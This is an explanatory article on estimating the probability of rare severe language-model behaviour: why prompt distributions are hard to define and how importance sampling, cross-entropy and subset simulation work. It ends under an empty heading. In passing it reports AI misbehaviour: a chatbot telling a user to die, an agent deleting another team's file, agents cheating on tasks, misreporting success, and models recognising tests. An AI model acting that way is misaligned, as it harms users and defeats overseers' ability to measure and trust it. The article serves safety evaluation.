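# Estimating the probability of rare severe behaviour in black-box language models when no input distribution is defined

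## What is being estimated, and why can it not simply be counted?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies release them as chatbots and as parts of other software, and people use them for almost anything that involves writing. Nearly all of the replies are harmless, but occasionally one is severely bad, and evaluators want to know before release how often that will happen.

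In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini sent such a reply to a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan who was using it for homework on the problems of ageing adults. The message called the student "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." Google responded that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. An evaluator would want to replace "sometimes" with a number, but can't calculate one from this incident because nobody outside Google knows how many conversations took place without a message like it.

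### Prompts, responses and access

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies: any instructions a developer has placed before the conversation, the earlier turns, and the user's latest message. In the Gemini case, the prompt was a whole exchange about ageing, up to and including the last question. The response is the string of tokens the model then produces.

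A language model produces tokens one at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same response. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the less probable tokens come up. At temperature 1.0, the software uses the probabilities as the model computed them. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens more strongly, and temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding.

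There are far too many possible responses to a prompt to list them all and add up the probabilities of the bad ones, though this would work in principle. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a small, old model whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token responses.

Many evaluators also have only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read responses but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing a response), gradients (how the output would shift if the weights changed) or token probabilities. Anyone testing someone else's commercial model usually has only this access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed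 for this setting. Evaluators may also have less control over decoding. The paper used greedy decoding for ten models with downloadable weights, but the provider's default sampling for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The tail probability

Let D be a prompt distribution, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every prompt the model might receive. Draw a prompt x from D, send it to the model and call the response y. A severity score r(y) turns the response into a number that is larger when the behaviour is worse, and a threshold t marks the point at which it counts as severe. The tail probability is

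p = Pr[ r(y) ≥ t ], where x comes from D and y is the model's response to x.

The name refers to the far end, or tail, of the spread of scores. A higher t is further into the tail, so p either falls or stays the same.

Some behaviours have an obvious score. In August 2025, Gemini repeated the words "I am a disgrace" 86 times after failing to fix a user's coding bug, as PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* recounts. A Google product lead attributed this to an "infinite looping bug". Eshra and colleagues score this kind of repetition by calculating the shares of two-token, three-token and four-token sequences in a response that are distinct, multiplying the three shares together and subtracting the product from 1. Varied prose scores low. Counting words instead of tokens, the 86 copies contain only four distinct word pairs among 343 and score above 0.99999,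 which exceeds the researchers' threshold of 0.99. The other behaviour they study is over-generation, where the score is the length of the response and the threshold is 20,000 tokens.

A threat or a set of dangerous instructions has no such ready measure, so evaluators commonly have a second model score the response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge model that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted a response as harmful at 0.75 or above. Other events are yes-or-no, such as Yang and colleagues' example of an AI agent that issues a combination of commands deleting important data. The definition still covers this case, with a score of 1 for deletion, 0 for anything else, and t = 1. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit,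 treats the whole problem as yes-or-no. Given a model and an input distribution, the task is to estimate how often the output has a particular property. However, a two-valued score does not show which harmless responses came close to being harmful, and some of the faster estimation methods depend on that information.

### Two sources of randomness

Chance enters p twice. D supplies the prompt, and then, unless decoding is greedy, sampling supplies the response. Write q(x) for the per-prompt probability, the chance that one fixed prompt x yields a response scoring at least t. Then

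p = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all prompts x,

which makes p the average of q over the prompt distribution. Under greedy decoding q(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is the share of D on which the model fails. Under sampling q(x) can lie anywhere in between.

Two models with the same p can fail in very different ways. Suppose p is one in a million. One model might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on the others. A user who retried that prompt would get the same failure, and the developer would have a specific fault to look for. The other model might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt. Retrying would then almost always avoid the failure, and there would be no bad prompt to find.

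Angell and colleagues found that testing a model with one greedy response per request can miss harmful behaviour that repeated sampling reveals. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, without adding wording designed to get round a model's safety training. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1.0, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. The most resistant of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. If the probability of a harmful response to a prompt is about one in ten thousand, 10,000 samples will include at least one more often than not, while a single greedy response would usually give an estimate of zero. All 313 requests asked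 for something harmful, so these percentages do not give a rate for ordinary users.

Studies of "rare behaviour" may therefore be measuring different things. In ARC's experiments, and in those of Eshra and colleagues on downloadable models, only the prompt is random. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and study the sampling of the response. A person using a commercial chatbot is usually exposed to both sources of randomness. One response to each freshly drawn prompt is enough to estimate p, because every such trial fails with probability p whichever source causes the failure. Collecting the same total number of responses from fewer prompts gives a less precise estimate wherever q varies between prompts.

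### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw n prompts independently from D, collect one response to each, and divide the number of failures by n. This method is called direct sampling, or naive Monte Carlo. Its estimate is correct on average for any n, and it needs only black-box access to the model.

Its weakness is scatter. The expected number of failures is np, and the standard deviation of that number is √(np(1−p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error, √((1−p)/(np)), which for small p is very nearly

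1/√(np).

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the evaluator can expect to see. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and if the probability of failure, p, is 0.00001, finding that many takes about ten million prompts. Halving the error would take about forty million prompts.

Counting works for common behaviours. Eshra and colleagues begin every run with 200 prompts and accept the plain count if at least 20 of them fail. With 20 failures, the relative error is about 0.21. If p is 0.00001, the same 200 prompts would produce 0.002 failures on average. The researchers capped their runs on the two commercial models because of the cost of calling them, and the longest of those runs used 3,700 evaluations. Ten million evaluations would be about 2,700 times as many, and a person or an automated grader would have to score every response.

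Counting can still work if the model is small enough. ARC studied transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers, and chose events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. It established the true probabilities by direct sampling, using a very large number of samples, then limited each method it tested to roughly 65,000 runs of the model. In that many runs, an event at the top of the probability range would occur 0.65 times on average, and one at the bottom 0.000065 times, so direct sampling would typically give a count of zero.

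A count of zero still gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the true probability is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact binomial method that Eshra and colleagues use for their direct counts, has a slightly higher upper end, near 3.7/n. A thousand prompts without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, but they cannot distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand prompts from one that never fails. The bound also requires independent draws, so it would not apply to a thousand rewordings of a dozen questions.

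### Deployment volume

Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on how much the model will be used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. Angell and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a model receives a million queries a day and a failure with probability one in a million happens about once a day on average. Their footnote also puts the chance of at least one failure at about 1, but the approximation behind that figure holds only when the expected number of failures is well below one. The actual chance is about 63% for a single day and more than 99.9% for a week.

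Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure the aggregate risk. For n particular queries with per-prompt probabilities q(x₁) to q(xₙ), it is one minus the product of the terms 1−q(xᵢ). If the queries are independent draws from D, its average value is 1−(1−p)^n, so p and n determine the expected risk but don't identify which prompts the risk comes from.

Real volumes are far above a million. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and it had some 700 million weekly users. By December 2026, it had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The table shows the effort needed to measure a probability alongside its consequences, treating each message as an independent draw from D.

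| Tail probability | Prompts for 10% relative error | Clean prompts needed for a 95% bound at this level | Expected failures a day at 1 million queries | Expected failures a day at 2.5 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 | 10 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3 million | 1 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 3 billion | 0.001 | 2.5 |

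If a failure only wastes computing time, 2,500 a day may be tolerable. Yang and colleagues consider more severe failures, such as an agent deleting a company's production database or making an irreversible financial transaction, and for these even the bottom row matters. A developer could release the model and count failures in use, where the volume is large enough, but the developer needs the estimate before users encounter those failures.

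More efficient sampling can reduce the numbers in the second column, sometimes greatly, but it cannot supply the prompt distribution D that all the calculations so far assume. The relative error, the 3/n bound and the aggregate risk all describe prompts drawn from D, and a different D would give the same model a different p. The estimate of one failure a day at a million queries likewise assumes that one in a million is the failure rate on the queries users send. Jones and colleagues use separate symbols for the evaluation and deployment distributions, but assume the two are equal in order to forecast. ARC's definition allows any distribution that can be formally specified, but nobody has specified one for a general-purpose chatbot.

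## Why is there no ready-made distribution over prompts?

Engineers in other fields routinely estimate the chance of rare failures, usually starting from a measured distribution of inputs. For a tall building, one such input is wind speed. Weather stations have recorded wind speeds for decades, so an engineer can fit a distribution to the yearly maxima and estimate the speed that the wind at a site will exceed about once a century. Winds can also be ordered by strength, and a frame that withstands a strong gust will usually withstand a weaker one, so an engineer who doubts the figures can design for a stronger wind than any on record.

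### The operational profile

Software makers can count what people do with their software. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called the result an operational profile, "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". It lists everything the system does, with a probability for each entry. In the part of a telephone product's profile that Musa (1999) gives, voice calls that involve no pager and reach someone make up 18% of operations, similar calls that nobody answers make up 17%, and fax calls make up 15%. Testers who draw test cases in these proportions can expect the failure rate in testing to resemble the failure rate in use.

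This works because a telephone product performs a short list of operations. A chatbot has no such list, and if an evaluator invented one, each entry, such as "write an email" or "explain a medical result", would cover prompts on which the model's chance of failing differs enormously.

Even with a good profile, testing can only establish so much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered computers on civil aircraft, for which the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

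t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This equals one half when t = t₀, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure must first watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the common faults first. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

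These calculations assume that the test inputs are statistically representative of real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment and can vary considerably between users. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software, so they could not use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Testers also could not apply an extra-heavy load, as structural engineers do, because software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events and usually has no identifiable stress to increase.

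Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), after cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They found that doubts about the test set-up, and about how to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, then became more important. Similarly, once an evaluator can collect millions of responses from a language model, the main doubt is whether the prompts were the right ones.

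### Obstacles to a distribution over prompts

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^40, or about 10^188, possible strings of 40 tokens, and many real prompts are far longer. ChatGPT's users send 2.5 billion messages a day, or just under 10^12 a year. Most long prompts will appear in a record of that traffic once or never, so nobody can estimate their probabilities by counting, the way a telephone company can for fax calls. Tokens are also discrete, so no prompt lies halfway between "delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups". A small change in wording can completely change the response.

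Giving every string the same probability requires no data, but almost every string drawn this way is gibberish. Even if 500 of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each position, only one 40-token string in 10^80 would make sense throughout, so an evaluator would almost certainly never draw one. The resulting failure rate would be a real probability, but it would describe the model's behaviour on gibberish.

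Most real prompts are private, so outsiders who collect failures, such as the Gemini threat, don't know the total number of prompts and can't calculate a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts, and a classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail.

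Even AI companies have only a partial view of how people use their models. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their sample covered only users who let the company use their data to improve models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file. A failure that occurs mostly when people upload documents would rarely appear in this sample.

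Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools, privacy changes and the season among the causes. For the typical behaviour they tracked, the rate varied more within one model's life than between that model and its successor, although OpenAI's adjustments to the product during those months may explain some of this. The problem is more basic for an unreleased model, which has no users, so its deployment distribution (the prompts that people will send it after release) does not exist yet. Evaluators can look at what people sent the previous model, but a more capable one may attract tasks that nobody had bothered to try.

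People also change their prompts in response to what a model does, whereas wind does not get stronger because a beam is weak. They reword requests that went badly, give up on tasks the model cannot handle and share tricks that work. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns of users who stumble on inputs that the developer never tested, and of others who search for harmful ones with more resources than the developer had. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats the safety training can send it a thousand times or post it online, so the prompt becomes more common because the model fails on it.

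Agents are models that act through software tools, so their prompts also depend on the state of the outside world. At each step, an agent's prompt includes the results of its earlier actions, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and a typical run can involve hundreds of actions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion might have been harmless a week later, after that team had finished with the file.

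For an agent, an evaluator needs a distribution over the state of files, networks and other people's work as well as over requests. Williams and colleagues point out that reconstructing this state exactly can be infeasible, while running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to forecast. The distribution of later prompts also depends partly on the agent under test, because two agents with the same task may open different files and see different text from then on.

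### What estimators need

Eshra and colleagues identify the lack of a "tractable" prompt distribution as a key challenge. Whether a distribution is tractable depends on the estimation method. Direct sampling requires only a way to draw prompts, but the draws must also be reproducible if a second evaluator is to check the result or if two models are to be given the same test.

Faster methods have further requirements. Subset simulation takes the prompts that have produced the worst responses so far and alters them slightly to look for even worse responses. It therefore needs a way to move from one prompt to a nearby one that preserves the original distribution, so that improbable prompts do not crowd out probable ones. It also works best when nearby prompts tend to produce similar responses. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, in which failures are more common,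 and multiplies each result by the prompt's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. An evaluator must therefore be able to calculate this ratio.

| | Uniformly random strings | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing prompts | Easy | Easy for the company that holds the records |
| Reproducing the draws | Anyone can, from a published random seed | Only people with access can, while the company keeps the records |
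| Moving to a nearby prompt | Change one token | Possible, but the records do not show how probable the new prompt is |
| Computing a prompt's probability | About 1 in 10^188 for every 40-token string | Unknown for almost every prompt |
| Resemblance to real use | None | Good for the users and months covered |

A file of 1.3 million different conversations illustrates the two weak entries for recorded traffic. Drawing from the file at random gives each conversation a probability of one in 1.3 million and everything else a probability of zero. A recorded prompt with one word changed would have a probability of zero, even if thousands of people will type it next month. An evaluator could fit a statistical model to the file and use its probabilities instead, but the estimate would then depend on the fitted model as well as on the traffic.

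Random strings are easy to work with mathematically but have no relevance to real use. Recorded traffic is relevant, but evaluators can do little with it except sample from it. A reference distribution is one that an evaluator chooses and fixes so that others can reproduce and compare results. Most proposals for one give up some realism to make the distribution easier to work with mathematically.

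### How the mix of prompts changes the answer

Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts of one type, A, and on one in a million of all other prompts. Type A might be requests to reconcile two long spreadsheets. If a is type A's share of traffic, the tail probability is

p = a × 0.01 + (1 − a) × 0.000001.

When these requests make up 0.01% of traffic, p is about 0.000002, and they account for half of all failures. The company then adds a button for uploading spreadsheets, which raises their share of traffic to 10% and p to about 0.001. At a million queries a day, failures rise from about two a day to about a thousand, although nobody has changed the model.

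Testing on the old traffic would probably not have given a warning. An evaluator who drew 300,000 prompts from it would have about a 55% chance of seeing no failures. The sample would include only about 30 spreadsheet requests, and the model would have roughly a three-in-four chance of handling all of them without failing. If the evaluator saw no failures, the 3/n rule would put p below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. That bound would be valid for the old traffic, but the failure rate after the change would be about 100 times the bound.

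Measuring type A separately would solve this if the evaluator knew that the failures were concentrated in spreadsheet requests. Ten thousand of these requests would produce about 100 failures, enough for a relative error of 10%, and the company could recalculate p whenever the mix changed. But if nobody has seen the behaviour yet, the evaluator usually can't know which division of the traffic matters.

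### What a benchmark rate measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and its main score is usually an average over them. If every task counts equally, the failure rate is the probability of failure under a distribution that gives each task the same weight and all other prompts zero. The designers choose this distribution when they choose the tasks, even if they don't describe it as one.

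Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

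Each scenario contributes 4% of the score. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as the 4.1% that Claude Opus 5.5 received. Its score would be the same however often people gave it the troublesome task in practice. It would cheat on at least half of its jobs if they gave it that task half the time, but on only one job in a million if the task made up a millionth of its work and it behaved well on everything else.

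The reported interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. More runs might narrow it, but they would not make the 25 scenarios representative of the work people give to agents. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so anyone who knew how often agents work in each kind of environment could reweight the scores. The tracker is more reliable for comparing models, because every model faces the same scenarios. A gap as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8% would probably remain under many different weightings, but two models with similar scores could easily swap ranks.

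Other measurements of cheating also depend heavily on the choice of tasks and instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A benchmark designer can therefore raise or lower the measured cheating rate by changing the share of hard tasks.

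Collecting real sessions avoids invented tasks, but the result still depends on whose sessions they are. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from coding agents used at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so another group of programmers might have produced a different figure.

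Benchmark tasks can also differ from real prompts in a way that reweighting cannot correct, because models can often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of standard test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The model also reasoned about the process overseeing it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of test runs, depending on the group of tests.

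An evaluator can still choose a distribution, publish it and calculate a probability under it. Eshra and colleagues do this, and ask readers to treat their probabilities as "controlled reference measures" instead of estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment.

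## Given a distribution, how are very small probabilities estimated?

Once an evaluator has fixed D, estimating p is an ordinary statistics problem that physicists and engineers have worked on for decades. Direct sampling needs about 100/p draws for a relative error of 10%, but their methods can succeed with far fewer.

An example with a single random number shows how the methods work. Let Z follow the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and count a draw as a failure if it is above 4. Z represents both the prompt and its severity score. The exact probability of failure is about 0.0000317, which we can use to check estimates. Direct sampling would need about 3.2 million draws for a relative error of 10%.

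### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces D with a failure-rich distribution G, known as the proposal. Let f(x) be 1 if the response to prompt x reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Then

p = Σ D(x) · f(x) = Σ G(x) · [D(x)/G(x)] · f(x), summed over all prompts x.

The ratio D(x)/G(x) is the prompt's weight, w(x). The right-hand side is the average of w(x) · f(x) over prompts drawn from G, so an evaluator can draw n prompts from G, add up the weights of those that fail, and divide by n. This estimate is unbiased (correct on average) for any n, provided that G can produce every failing prompt that D can produce.

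In the Gaussian example, a sensible proposal is the same bell curve shifted to centre on 4. Half of its draws are failures. A draw at exactly 4 has a weight of about 0.00034, and a draw at 5, which is much rarer under the original curve, has a weight of about 0.000006. With this proposal, about 450 draws give a relative error of 10%.

The ideal proposal is D restricted to the failing prompts:

G*(x) = D(x) · f(x) / p.

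Every draw from G* fails and has a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives p. Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation* that nobody can use G* directly, because writing it down requires the unknown p. Like G*, a practical proposal should aim to produce all the kinds of failure in the same proportions as D.

A proposal that favours one kind of failure can give a badly misleading estimate. In the earlier spreadsheet example, with p at about 0.000002, requests that make up 0.01% of traffic cause half the failures. An evaluator who suspects these requests might make them half of a 10,000-prompt sample. At their failure rate of 1%, about 50 of them fail, each with a weight of 0.0002, which gives an estimate of 0.000001. The other 5,000 prompts fail one time in a million, so there is only a 0.5% chance that any of them fails. If one does fail, its weight of about 2 raises the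 estimate to roughly 0.0002. The method is correct on average because of these rare overestimates, but in 199 runs out of 200 the evaluator gets about half the true value.

Beck and Zuev demonstrate the same problem in a simulation of a convecting fluid under random forces, where the system fails if its path leaves a certain region. Ten random numbers describe the forces, and the combinations that cause failure form two separate clusters. Over 100 runs, a proposal that covered both clusters gave an average estimate of 0.0034, with a relative error of 8.3%. Direct sampling gave the same average with a relative error of 17%. A proposal centred on only one cluster gave about half that estimate, 0.0018, but had the lowest relative error, 5.5%. Close agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that a proposal is accurate.

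Long inputs make a good proposal harder to find, because a prompt's weight is the product of the ratios of D to G at each token. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, and the ratio at each position is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. The average weight is 1, but a prompt with 20 positions of each kind has a weight of 0.75^20, or about 0.003. A small number of prompts with very large weights bring the average up to 1. Even with 10,000 draws, the average of the weights alone would have a relative error of about 87%, and a sample with too few of the large weights gives an estimate that is too low. When Beck and Zuev lengthened their simulation from ten random inputs to 100, importance sampling went from accurate to strongly underestimating the probability.

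### Learning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is a way of finding a good proposal by trial. The evaluator chooses a family of distributions G_v with adjustable parameters v, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal G*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ G*(x) · ln[ G*(x) / G_v(x) ],

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Only the G_v part depends on v, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

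Σ D(x) · f(x) · ln G_v(x).

This means fitting the family to the failing prompts as if they were the data. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) gives the solution for variables with a fixed set of possible values, such as tokens. If the proposal picks each token independently, a token's new probability at a given position is the weighted fraction of failing prompts that have that token there.

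At the start, though, the evaluator usually has no failing prompts to fit the proposal to. It begins with a lower threshold, set so that the worst 10% of a first sample count as failures, and fits the proposal to those. Sampling from the new proposal produces worse responses, so the evaluator can raise the threshold and fit again. It repeats these steps until the threshold reaches t, then draws a final, larger sample to compute the estimate.

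de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, applied this to a network of five links with random lengths, where a failure means that the shortest route across is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 draws and a final sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 0.0000134, with a relative error of 3%. Direct sampling needed 100 million draws to reach the same precision. The fitted proposal also showed which links mattered. The average length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.13.

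A proposal distribution over prompts has many more parameters than the one for this network. If it chooses each of 40 tokens independently from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has two million probabilities to fit, but the worst 100 prompts in a sample contain at most 4,000 tokens. Any token that does not appear in those prompts gets a probability of zero, so later samples can never include it. Unless the evaluator sets a minimum probability for every token, these zeros violate the condition that makes importance sampling unbiased.

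The staged method can be inaccurate even with only 80 variables. Kroese and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that at least 48 of 80 independent events happen when each has a probability of 0.1. The true value is about 8.1 × 10^-28, but the method typically gave about 3 × 10^-28 because the fitted proposal did not resemble the ideal one closely enough. According to *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020), existing families of proposals work with this method only up to some hundreds of dimensions, unless the analyst can first identify a few combinations of inputs that determine failure.

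### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't need this kind of proposal. Au and Beck (2001) introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* for engineering systems, such as tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the underlying idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting.

The method replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Choose thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < t_m = t, and let F_k be the event that the severity score reaches t_k. A response that reaches a higher threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so the events are nested, and

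p = Pr[F₁] · Pr[F₂ | F₁] · … · Pr[F_m | F_(m−1)].

Each factor after the first is the probability that the score reaches a threshold given that it has reached the previous one. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) compares this to tossing a coin. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but it is the product of twenty probabilities of one half, each of which is easy to measure.

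Nobody knows in advance where the thresholds should go, so the procedure sets them as it runs:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and score the responses.
2. Set the first threshold so that the worst 100 scores are above it. The estimate of the first factor is then 0.1 by construction.
3. Use those 100 inputs as starting points for generating 900 more that also score above the threshold. Together they form a sample of 1,000 from D restricted to F₁.
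4. Set the next threshold at the worst 10% of the new sample, and repeat until at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs reach t. The share that reach t is the last factor.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because drawing from D and discarding everything below the threshold would be as wasteful as direct sampling. Subset simulation instead uses a Markov chain, a sequence in which each input is a random alteration of the one before. The first of two tests compares how probable the new and old values are under D, which keeps improbable values from becoming too common. The second requires the new value to be above the threshold. In the Gaussian example, suppose the threshold is 1.28 and the chain is at 1.5. The bell curve is about half as high at 1.9 as at 1.5, so a proposed move to 1.9 passes the first test with probability 0.51. A move to 1.1 always passes the first test, because the curve is higher there,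 but it fails the second because 1.1 is below the threshold. After a rejected move, the chain stays where it is and the procedure counts the old value again.

If a chain's starting point follows D restricted to the current event, so does every later point. The 100 starting points already follow this distribution, so the early part of each chain can be kept. When an input has many coordinates, Au and Beck's version applies the first test to each coordinate separately and then scores the altered input as a whole, so each move takes one evaluation however many coordinates there are.

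For the Gaussian example, the table shows the thresholds that an error-free run would produce.

| Sample drawn from | New evaluations | Next threshold | Share above it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values of Z | 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Z above 1.28 | 900 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Z above 2.33 | 900 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Z above 3.09 | 900 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Z above 3.72 | 900 | 4 (the target) | 0.317 | 0.0000317 |

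The total is 4,600 evaluations. The squared relative error of the estimate is the sum of the squared relative errors of the factors. Each factor of 0.1 contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, and the last contributes about 0.002. The sum is 0.038, and its square root gives a relative error of about 20%. Direct sampling would need a little over 800,000 draws to reach the same precision.

This calculation treats the 1,000 inputs at each level as independent, but successive inputs in a chain resemble each other. According to Beck and Zuev, numerical experiments suggest that this correlation roughly quadruples the squared error when the moves are a suitable size. Direct sampling would then need about 200,000 draws to match the accuracy of the 4,600 evaluations, which is still more than forty times as many. If the moves are too small, the new inputs are near-copies of the old ones, and if they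 are too large, the procedure rejects most of the new inputs. Zuev recommends a size at which between 30% and 50% of the altered inputs pass the second test.

The method saves more evaluations as the event becomes rarer. By Beck and Zuev's approximation, a relative error of 10% takes about 120,000 evaluations when p is one in a million and about 270,000 when p is one in a billion. Direct sampling takes 100 million and 100 billion. When p is 1%, the method saves nothing, so it makes sense to try direct sampling first. Zuev used 9,100 evaluations on an event with a probability of 10^-10 and got an estimate of 1.58 × 10^-10. An error of that size is typical for so few evaluations, and it would rarely matter to someone who needs to know whether a failure is one in a million or one in a billion.

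A run also gives the probability of reaching each intermediate threshold. An evaluator who is unsure how long a response must be to count as severe can see how quickly the probability falls as the threshold rises.

### What each method requires

The methods need different kinds of information about the prompts, the responses and the model. The last row covers methods ARC is trying to develop, which calculate a probability from the model's weights and activations.

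| Method | Probabilities under D | Severity score | Nearby prompts | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Not needed | Yes-or-no is enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Importance sampling with a chosen proposal | The ratio D(x)/G(x) for every failing prompt | Yes-or-no is enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cross-entropy method | The same ratio | Graded | Not needed | Not needed |
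| Subset simulation | Enough to make moves that preserve D | Graded | Needed | Not needed |
| Calculation from internals | A description of D that the calculation can use | Yes-or-no is enough | Not needed | Needed |

Subset simulation usually generates each input from independent Gaussian numbers, because it is easy to make a small change to those numbers and calculate its effect on the probability. Eshra and colleagues do this for language models by converting Gaussian numbers into prompts.

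With a yes-or-no score, a first sample of 1,000 will probably be all zeros. No threshold can then separate the worst 100, so neither the cross-entropy method nor subset simulation can advance, and the evaluator has to return to direct sampling. A coarse score can cause the same problem. Suppose a judge model scores harmfulness in steps of 0.25, and only 4% of responses score above zero. The worst 10% then include many zeros, so the first threshold is zero. The evaluator could raise it to 0.25 and accept a first factor of 0.04, but that would leave only 40 starting points in a sample of 1,000.

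Even a finely graded score helps only if it rises as responses get closer to failure. The number of tokens, for example, is different for almost every response, but it would be useless for finding threats if threatening responses were not longer than others.

### Badly chosen thresholds and scores

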